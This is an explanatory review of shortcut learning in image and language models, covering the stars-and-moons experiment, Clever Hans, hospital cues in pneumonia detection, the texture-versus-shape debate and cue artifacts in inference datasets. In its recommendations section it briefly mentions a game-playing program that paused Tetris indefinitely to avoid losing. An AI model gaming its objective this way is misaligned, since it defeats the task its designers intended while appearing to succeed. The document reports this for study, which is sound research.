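# Shortcut learning in vision and language models

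## What is shortcut learning?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained models to solve a task with cues that work on the training data and similar test data but fail when conditions change. The models are mostly neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that a training procedure tunes on examples. A network that sorts photographs may label cows correctly when they stand on grass but miss a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals not in its training data. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital alone was enough for a reasonably good guess.

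Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected these failures with many others and argued that they are symptoms of one problem. The problem was not new, and it still goes by several names. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), treats "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behaviour" and "confounders" as terms for the same problem, which researchers have studied in separate lines of work. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares the remedies that came out of them.

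### Stars and moons

One small experiment by Geirhos and colleagues illustrates most of the vocabulary. They made 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a single star and half a single moon. These images and their correct answers (the labels) are the training set. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right.

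A feature is any property of the input that a model could use. Here the candidates include the outline of the shape, the number of white pixels and the location. A decision rule is the relation between input and answer that a model ends up with. Ordinary training finds one by empirical risk minimisation (ERM): an optimiser changes the parameters, step by step, so as to lower the average loss over the training examples. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. For n training images the quantity to minimise is

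L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ −log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label and θ the parameters. A network that gives the right label a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that image; at 99% the loss is 0.01. Nothing in the formula refers to outlines or locations.

The experimenters trained a fully connected network, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, or from every pixel if it is in the first layer. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and easily classified new images made in the same way. This second check is an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, in which the test examples are new but come from the same distribution as the training data. The experimenters then tested the network on 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons placed anywhere on the canvas, and accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance level.

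This was an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data. That difference is called a distribution shift. A rule based only on which quarter of the canvas a shape is in will be right half the time once location is random, so 51% is what one would expect from a network that had learned only where the shapes sit. Location was the shortcut feature, because it predicted the label in training and on similar test data but not under changed conditions. The outline was the core feature, the property that the designers meant the model to use.

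A convolutional network, trained on the same images with the same loss and optimiser, scored 100% on both sets. Such a network slides the same small filters over the whole image, and this one then averaged the results across the canvas, so the shape's position did not affect its output. A network that measured only the amount of white would also have scored 100%, because the moons were smaller than the stars and the test moved the shapes without resizing them. The result therefore doesn't show that the convolutional network had learned the outline.

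### Four kinds of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets by the tests they pass. The largest set contains all possible rules, the second contains the rules that fit the training set, the third contains those that also pass an i.i.d. test, and the innermost contains the intended solution.

| Kind of rule | Training set | i.i.d. test | o.o.d. test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
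| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| Overfitting | passes | fails | fails | Look the image up in a list of the 4,000 training images |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails | Go by location, or by the number of white pixels |
| Intended solution | passes | passes | passes | Go by the outline of the shape |

Shortcuts are harder to notice than overfitting, an older and more familiar problem, because ordinary testing detects overfitting but not shortcuts. Two models can have the same leaderboard score even though only one has learned the intended rule.

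Whether a model passes or fails in the o.o.d. column depends on which changes somebody thought to test. Randomising the location exposes the location rule but not the pixel-counting rule, and randomising the size does the reverse. The result also depends on which solution somebody intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", a phrase that people have since argued over. For most real tasks, nobody can write the intended solution down, which is why models have to learn it from examples.

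*Navigating Shortcuts* defines shortcuts in terms of features instead of tests. Some input features are relevant to solving a task in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. This clearly separates spurious correlations, which are properties of the data, from shortcuts, which are properties of the model. The correlation can be of any strength. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had required the spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label and to occur with more than one label, which excludes perfect correlations such as the one in the stars and moons example, where location perfectly predicts the label in the training set.

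### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos and colleagues give a three-step causal account of shortcut learning in real systems. Each step is an empirical claim, and the toy experiment illustrates these claims but does not show whether they hold for large models.

Shortcut learning begins with the data, which contain what the paper calls shortcut opportunities. For example, cows graze, so photographs of cows tend to show grass. *Navigating Shortcuts* separates correlations like this one, which exist in the world, from those that arise in sampling, as when every waterbird picture in a collection happens to carry a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. A more representative sample would remove the signature correlation but not the one between cows and grass. Some shortcut opportunities are obvious, while others are fine-grained image patterns almost invisible to people. Geirhos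 and colleagues add that collecting more data rarely removes shortcut opportunities.

Discriminative learning only requires a model to tell the classes apart, so a classifier can rely on any feature that separates them in the data at hand, whereas a generative model has to capture what whole examples look like. According to the paper, cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. This is plausible because if location already brings the probability of the right label to 99%, learning the outline as well can lower the loss on that image by only about 0.01. As evidence, the paper cites image classifiers that rely on surface texture and largely ignore shape, and networks whose decisions depend on a single predictive pixel. It also notes a parallel in animal learning called the blocking effect, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash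 of light sometimes fails to learn that a new, equally reliable cue also predicts food.

Averaging the loss over all examples makes the problem worse. Suppose that 95 of every 100 cow photographs show grass. A rule that detects grass finds 95% of the cows and misses only the few that stand elsewhere. Ye, Zheng and colleagues explain this formally in terms of the empirical risk minimization (ERM) objective, which ignores the spurious attribute. If that attribute is strongly tied to the label and relatively easy to learn, the trained model will give it priority. The average loss can then be low while the loss on the worst-served group of examples is high.

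Networks that learn shortcuts still generalise to new inputs, sometimes very unfamiliar ones, but they do so using whichever features they happened to learn. For example, a standard image network labels an abstract pattern of curves as a guitar with high certainty, although the pattern is unlike anything in its training set. The set of images that such networks label as guitars is enormous, and many of them look like noise to a person. Yet rotating an ordinary photograph or adding a little noise, neither of which would bother a person, can change the network's label. Geirhos and colleagues therefore describe the problem as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". How well a network performs after the inputs shift depends on whether the features it learned are still present.

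Inductive bias is everything in the architecture, data, loss and optimiser that makes some solutions easier to learn than others, and it determines which of several sufficient features a network learns. The two networks in the experiment saw the same data but learned different rules because their inductive biases differed. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a version for general readers by three of the same authors, remarks that location and shape both solve the training problem, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer either. That is true of the data alone, but the rest of the set-up can favour one of them.

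Architecture is the clearest of the four sources of bias. A fully connected network has a separate weight for each of the 40,000 pixels, so it can easily use position, but it would have to relearn the outline of a star for every place where a star can appear. In a convolutional network, the outline is easier to learn than the position. Training data create opportunities for shortcuts, but they are also a source of bias, since researchers have weakened specific shortcuts, such as texture, by altering the training images. The loss function also matters, and a modified version of cross-entropy can force a network to use all the information available. The standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, leans towards simple functions. Large steps favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small steps allow complex patterns and memorisation. How the four sources interact was poorly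 understood in 2020, and the paper limits strong claims to simple cases.

It nonetheless concludes that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". As it stands, this is close to circular. If "easy" just means "what the network learned", no experiment could contradict it. Human intuition doesn't help much in judging what is easy either. In the stars-and-moons images, neither the left–right position nor the top–bottom position predicts the label on its own, so a model that relies on position has to combine the two. That rule is more awkward to state than "stars have points", but the fully connected network learned it anyway. The claim is testable only if someone measures how easy a feature is before training and then checks which one the network uses.

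### A horse, some rats, students and datasets

Psychologists saw the same pattern long before neural networks. In early twentieth-century Germany, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of spurious correlations, opens with him and describes modern models as "no different". The original experiments on Hans amounted to a careful o.o.d. test.

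In *Clever Hans* (1911), Oskar Pfungst describes showing numbered cards to a horse named Hans. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. When Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials with the questioner in view and 6% of 35 trials with the questioner out of sight. Hans was responding to a tiny upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst also reported that anyone who knew the signs could make Hans respond by giving them deliberately.

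In an earlier round with smaller blinders, observers could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of those correctly. His owner counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual cue. A test that only partly removes a shortcut can mislead in the same way.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats at Oxford that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling subtle colours apart, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The source is a colleague's recollection from the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019, so the story is useful mainly as an illustration.

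The published evidence on students is correlational. Scouller (1998), in *The influence of assessment method on students' learning approaches*, asked 206 education students how they had prepared for a multiple-choice exam and for an essay on the same course. They were more likely to report surface learning, such as memorising, for the exam and deep learning for the essay. Students who reported deep strategies tended to do worse on the exam, while those who reported surface strategies tended to write poorer essays. Geirhos and colleagues read this as showing that surface learning helps on multiple-choice exams. Questionnaires cannot establish that causal claim, but the results fit the idea that students can get good marks on a narrow test with a strategy that a broader test would expose.

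Within machine learning, the closest precursor is work on dataset bias. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance. Even when pictures were cropped to show only cars, it could tell five collections apart with 61% accuracy, against 20% for chance; one collection favoured side views, another racing cars. They also trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others. They scored each classifier by average precision, which measures how well it ranks pictures with cars above pictures without. The average score fell from 53.4 on the collection used for training to 27.5 on the others. Some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty between the test sets rather than from shortcuts. A classifier for people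 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored higher on the other collections (33.9) than on ImageNet itself (20.7).

Newer datasets still have these signatures. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing game with a modern network and three huge, varied web collections. The network identified the source of unseen images with 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. As a control, they split a single collection into random "datasets". The network could then only memorise individual images, and the task soon became intractable. The real collections therefore differ in ways that a network can learn, but it takes a separate test to show whether a network trained to recognise objects uses those differences.

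### Morgan's Canon and the recommendations

Comparative psychologists drew a rule from cases like these. In 1903 Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by higher mental processes if lower ones would account for it. Geirhos and colleagues adapt the rule to machine learning: researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability, such as understanding language, if its results can be "adequately explained by shortcut learning". One way to follow the rule is to test how well a deliberately limited model performs. If a system can answer questions about a film without being given the film, high scores on those questions are weak evidence that a system understands films.

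Critics have pointed out that caution can become a bias of its own. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against overlooking incidental obstacles that make a competent language model perform badly, and against dismissing a model's strategy as incompetent because it differs from the human one. A preprint of the article, *Anthropocentric bias* (2024), observes that psychologists who study people separate performance from competence in both directions, since a person can score well without having an ability or score badly despite having it. With language models, researchers mostly use the distinction to discount good scores. The correction is fair, because the canon favors a simpler explanation only when it adequately accounts for the behavior. The claim that a model uses a shortcut is itself a hypothesis about how the model works. Pfungst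 supported his conclusion by finding the cue and manipulating it, and a drop in accuracy on a new test is weaker evidence than that.

The 2020 paper closes with four recommendations. Researchers should connect failures that different fields study separately, such as biased hiring tools and a game-playing program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. They should interpret results carefully and distinguish a score on a dataset from the ability the dataset is supposed to measure. They should make out-of-distribution tests standard practice, choosing tests that have a clear shift and a well-defined right answer and that current models struggle with. Finally, they should work out what makes a solution easy to learn by separating the effects of architecture, data, loss and optimiser. The paper concludes that researchers will probably never overcome shortcut learning entirely.

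The article in The Gradient adds a fifth recommendation, which is to ask whether a task is worth solving at all. A network may find a cue that lets it predict credit scores from skin colour, and its accuracy can make an ill-founded task look sound.

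## Which shortcuts do image classifiers take?

Some shortcuts that researchers have found in image classifiers use cues outside the object, such as the scenery behind an animal or the marks a hospital leaves on an X-ray. Others use features of the object itself, the best known being surface texture. The evidence on scenery and hospital marks is fairly firm, but researchers still disagree about texture, mainly because it is hard to change an object's texture without changing anything else.

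### Animals in unfamiliar places

The cow-on-the-beach example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on three photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the tagger's top five labels included "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach photograph, the top five included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for the other they included "mammal" but not "cow". These three chosen photographs only illustrate the problem, and the paper's measurements use photographs of wild animals.

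Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Every picture from one camera has nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 such pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest and trained a convolutional network on pictures from ten of them. The network misclassified 19% of the animals at those ten sites on days outside the training set, and 41% at nine new sites in the same region.

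The overall mix of species was similar at the old and new sites, so a change in the mix probably doesn't explain the gap. But the mix varied from site to site, so recognising the site would have given the network a clue to the animal. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. That result is hard to interpret because cropping removes scenery but also enlarges the animal. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differed between sites, and the experiment does not separate their effects from that of the background. *WildIng* (2026) presents a wildlife model meant to cope with changes of region, and tests it on these pictures and on pictures from the Serengeti.

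### Marks of the hospital

The pneumonia detector is a clearer case because the researchers varied the shortcut themselves. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

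At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without examining the lungs, therefore scores 0.861 on the pooled test set. The network's scores are consistent with it using this shortcut. Telling the hospitals apart can help only when the test includes both, and the network scored higher on the pooled set than on X-rays from Mount Sinai alone (0.805) or the NIH alone (0.733).

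The researchers trained a second network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two systems. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped, but cropping them out would not have removed the shortcut. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

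One experiment varied the link between hospital system and pneumonia. Each sample had 20,000 patients, half from each system, and 5% of them had pneumonia. When both systems had the same 5% rate, the network scored 0.739 on the two systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Strengthening the link thus raised the i.i.d. score and lowered the o.o.d. score. This is the same kind of evidence as Pfungst's blinders, because the experimenters controlled the cue.

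Shortcuts like these do not harm every medical network. Networks that Zech and colleagues trained on X-rays from a single hospital system did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the original system. But training and testing at one hospital can still allow a shortcut. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their portable X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

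The paper also describes a possible shortcut that testing at more hospitals would miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network might learn to detect the tube. It could then score well at hospitals everywhere and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ordinary photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes from ImageNet, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They first trained networks on backgrounds alone, with the object blacked out or covered by a piece of the surroundings. These networks classified about 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the label.

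Xiao and colleagues tested whether networks trained on whole photographs use this information. They pasted each object onto the background of another picture from the same class, and then onto a background from a random class. Both versions contain flaws left by cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6–14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by 13–22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. The researchers checked whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of images explained this gap, and found no sign that either did.

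For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network classify the image as the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, found by searching through many backgrounds, and a typical background does much less harm.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, graded how far backgrounds were from matching their objects, instead of comparing matching backgrounds with random ones. They erased the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes, and pasted in other objects. They then ranked the pairings by the distance between trained classifiers' representations of the new object's class and the erased object's class. All 35 models tested became less accurate as this distance grew, losing about 9–19 percentage points between the closest and most distant pairings. When shown the filled-in scenes with no object added, six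 representative models predicted the missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time on average, out of 1,000 possible classes.

The decline depends on how one measures distance. When Bersch and colleagues ranked the pairings by the meanings of the class names, the curves looked quite different, and accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with human surroundings. The models are therefore misled by scenes that classifiers associate with other classes, which do not always look odd to a person.

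In all these experiments, the networks still relied mostly on the object. But a network can ignore the object almost completely when a shortcut is planted in its training images. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in each training image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The changed pixel had the same position and colour in every image of a class. A network trained on these images classified 16% of normal test images correctly, compared with 94% when trained on the original images. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 22% for five other architectures, including two small vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn how to combine information across them. This is an extreme case, because natural cues rarely predict the label as reliably as the planted pixel.

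Architecture still makes some difference. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added marks to images, using the marks' position and brightness as shortcut cues. Convolutional networks trained with a low learning rate resisted these cues best. Vision transformers almost entirely ignored the rest of the image, especially when they had no information about patch positions.

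### The cue-conflict experiment

In ordinary photographs, texture and shape go together, because cat fur nearly always appears on a cat-shaped body. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. For man-made things, it was often many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

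The researchers then combined the pictures by style transfer. This technique adjusts an image until, inside a neural network, its layout matches one picture and the statistics of its local patterns match another. This produced 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels to the 16 categories.

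The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

When an image's shape and texture suggested different objects, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, counting only answers that matched one of the two. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, chose the shape 22.1% of the time and the texture 77.9%. The other three networks chose the shape between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

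A further experiment showed that the architecture does not force a network to prefer texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape share of 81%.

They also showed why training on ordinary ImageNet might lead a network to use texture. They modified a ResNet-50 so that it could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate distant patches. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full network. On the repainted photographs, the restricted network's score fell to 10.0%. Tiny patches are therefore enough for much of the ImageNet task, which makes local texture a shortcut opportunity.

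### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the cue-conflict images. One is that style transfer copies more than texture. When it puts a chair texture on a boat, it also copies colours and pieces of chair, so a network that labels the image "chair" may be responding to the shapes of those pieces.

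Another objection is that the texture covers the whole image, background included, while the shape appears only once, so a network that pools evidence from across the image receives more evidence for the texture. An earlier paper, *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), supports this point. In its experiment, the background around the shape was gradually whitened, and every model's shape share rose as the background texture faded, reaching nearly 100% for one model. The experiment scored the models on triplets of an image, a shape match and a texture match, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those of 2018.

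The remaining objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged undecided participants towards shape. This seems unlikely to account for a share as high as 95.9%.

Burgert and colleagues also argue that the experiment measures the wrong thing. Images with conflicting cues show which cue a network follows, but the network may need a different one when the cues agree. They therefore took 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. Cutting a photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the overall outline, which they call global shape. A 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts of the object, or local shape. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduces texture, and converting to greyscale removes colour. The table gives the share of original accuracy that people and networks kept.

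| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling the pieces of a photograph leaves the texture inside each piece intact, but the standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy under a 6-by-6 shuffle. This suggests that it does not classify photographs mainly by fine texture. The same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy when trained with a newer recipe, which is longer and alters the training images more heavily. The architecture therefore doesn't determine how much a model depends on local shape either.

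The 80% and 28% scores are hard to compare directly because the two treatments differ in strength. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. As a control, the researchers drew the lines of an 8-by-8 grid over intact photographs, and the standard ResNet-50's score fell to 54%. Shuffling on that grid reduced it to 7%, so the lines explain some of the drop but far from all of it.

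The gain from newer training is similarly hard to interpret. That recipe blanks out rectangles in the training images and pastes in pieces of other images, so the network had already trained on images resembling cut-up photographs. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such overlaps between training and testing may affect their results.

Only 20 people took part, and each saw one version of each photograph, so about four people saw each version. The gap between people and the standard network on local shape is wide enough that a larger sample would be unlikely to reverse it. The choice of photographs is a bigger concern, because most were the ones on which a ResNet-50 was most confident. Such photographs may well contain several strong cues at once, so removing one would have little effect on recognition.

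A check across all 1,000 ImageNet classes supports the same conclusion. On average, the network kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. The 62% is well below the 80% in the main experiment. Selection may not fully explain that difference, since many ImageNet classes, such as dog breeds, are closely related and differ in fine detail.

The scoring was also strict, counting an answer only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. Accepting the most probable category instead raises the standard network's score from 28% to 36%. In each of these checks, removing local shape still lowered the network's score more than removing texture did.

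### What survives of the texture claim

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in samples of the original images. People often disagreed about the textures, with an agreement score of only 0.29, compared with 0.73 for the shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 labels, they named the shape's category for 4% of the images and the texture's for 21%. Shape share does not show how low these numbers are, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same share as one that gets 80% and 20%.

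Kim and colleagues then made 6,000 cleaner images, each showing only a shape or only a texture, and scored networks by how highly they ranked the right label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these images and 0.77 on the originals. The new figure is also biased, in this case towards one half, because the researchers picked categories with a distinctive shape or texture that networks could recognise and aimed to make the two cues equally informative.

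The evidence supports a narrower version of the texture claim. When texture fills an image and contradicts the shape, standard ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, while people classify by shape. Critics dispute the meaning of that result more than the result itself. Small patches are enough to classify much of ImageNet, and training on different images changes a network's preference between texture and shape. But the shuffling results conflict with the stronger claim that convolutional networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture. The standard ResNet-50 seems to depend much more than people do on structures larger than a fine pattern and smaller than an outline.

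The balance also changes with the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five collections of aerial and satellite images, and removing texture substantially hurt its performance on all five. This is unsurprising, since texture is arguably the core feature of classes like farmland and housing.

They did the same with five medical collections: tissue slides, retinas, blood cells, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Removing colour caused a large drop in performance for most of them (the X-rays were already colourless). Colour can be a real sign of disease, but it could also reflect a laboratory's stain or a clinic's camera, which would make it a shortcut like the hospital token. Removing colour shows that a network relies on it, but not which of these explanations is right. Finding out would require varying the link between colour and disease, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals.

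### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from images together with text. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to judge how well a text fits an image, so it can classify a photograph by picking the label that fits best. It comes close to people on local shape. In the shuffling experiment, the CLIP model kept 76% of its accuracy, as did the human participants, while a vision transformer of the same size trained on labelled images kept 64%. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart. All three preferred shape on the cleaner images, but only one showed a clear preference on the original cue-conflict images.

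Backgrounds still mislead CLIP. In the experiment by Bersch and colleagues, its accuracy declined with distance, just as the other models' did. Models that learn from captions thus seem to depend less on small details but still depend on scenery. These comparisons cannot show whether the captions are responsible, because CLIP's training images also differed in number and kind.

Chat models that answer questions about images may also take a shortcut by relying on the wording of the question and general knowledge instead of the image. Ordinary photographs do not expose this shortcut because they mostly agree with general knowledge. For example, a model can say that a zebra has four legs without using the picture. Withholding the image shows how many questions a model can answer without it, but the model may still use the image when it has one.

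Altering a familiar image is a more direct test. If a model is asked to count the legs of a zebra edited to have five and answers "four", it may be relying on what zebras usually look like, or it may count badly. A model that counts badly should also miscount unfamiliar objects, and its errors should not favour the usual number. The experiments on CLIP include no such test, so CLIP's results on shape and scenery provide little evidence about whether a chat model uses the image at all.

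## Which shortcuts do language models take, and do current ones still take them?

Language models have relied on single words, the overlap between two sentences, patterns in a prompt's examples and irrelevant tags. The clearest cases date from 2018 and 2019, when researchers usually trained a separate model for each task. In experiments from 2026, similar cues still affected much larger models, though none of these experiments included the strongest models available at the end of that year.

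### Judging two sentences from one

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The label describes a relation between the two sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than always giving the most common label.

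Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple classifier only the hypotheses from two large collections, SNLI and MNLI. SNLI's premises are photo captions, while MNLI's come from many kinds of text, such as fiction and telephone conversations. The classifier labelled 67.0% of SNLI items and 53.9% of MNLI items correctly, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

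The cues came from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses, one for each label, after reading a premise. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote the contradiction that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks" and the neutral hypothesis that she sells them to help provide for her family. Many workers used negation for contradictions and added a purpose for neutral hypotheses, so words like "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction and stated purposes became signs of neutrality. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged such habits, because the sample neutral answer included a purpose and the sample entailment included "animals" and "outdoors", words that became typical of entailment.

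These cues also inflated the scores of models that read both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. Some of that drop may have other causes, since items without cues can also be difficult in themselves. The model must also have learned something besides the cues to score as well as it did on the hard items.

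Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label, scoring 69.0% against 34.3% on SNLI. On one dataset it also beat the best published result for models that read both sentences, by 86.6% to 80.6%. The researchers point out that success without the premise is not always a shortcut, because a model might use legitimate knowledge of the world. For example, a person needs no premise to reject the hypothesis that people raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves. Their model did not seem to have such knowledge, since it scored no better than chance on the dataset containing this example.

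### Word overlap and the word "not"

Other shortcuts use both sentences but ignore how the words fit together. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models treated a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appeared in the premise. Among the MNLI training examples with complete overlap, 2,158 support this rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right for 89% of them. The researchers also suspected two narrower versions, in which the hypothesis repeats an unbroken run of words or a complete clause from the premise.

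In a test set called HANS, each shortcut rule gives the wrong answer for half of the items. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained on the entailment dataset MNLI and scored 84.1% on it, but scored 0% on HANS items that swapped subject and object in this way.

The pattern of errors on HANS is better evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop in accuracy. All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested were nearly always right when the overlap rule gave the right answer, and mostly wrong when it did not. If the sentences had simply been too hard, the models should have made errors on both kinds. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored about the same on both kinds, 75% and 77%.

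BERT probably had the information it needed, because other work had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blame mainly the training data, which rarely required a model to use that information. When they added 30,000 examples built like HANS to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS. But the added examples could also teach it a new shortcut. In one experiment, they included passive premises that do not entail their hypothesis but left out passive premises that do. BERT then got every example of the omitted kind wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

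The third early case is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are assumptions linking the reason to the claim. A model must pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people.

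Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, looked for words that gave the answer away. They counted the items in which a word appears in only one of the two warrants, and defined

coverage = those items / all items

productivity = those items in which the warrant with the word is right / those items

Each question offers two warrants, so a word is a useful cue if picking the warrant that contains it is right more than 50% of the time. The strongest cue was "not". It appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of questions, and picking that warrant was right in 61% of those. BERT's best run still scored 71% when it saw only the warrants, without the claim or reason.

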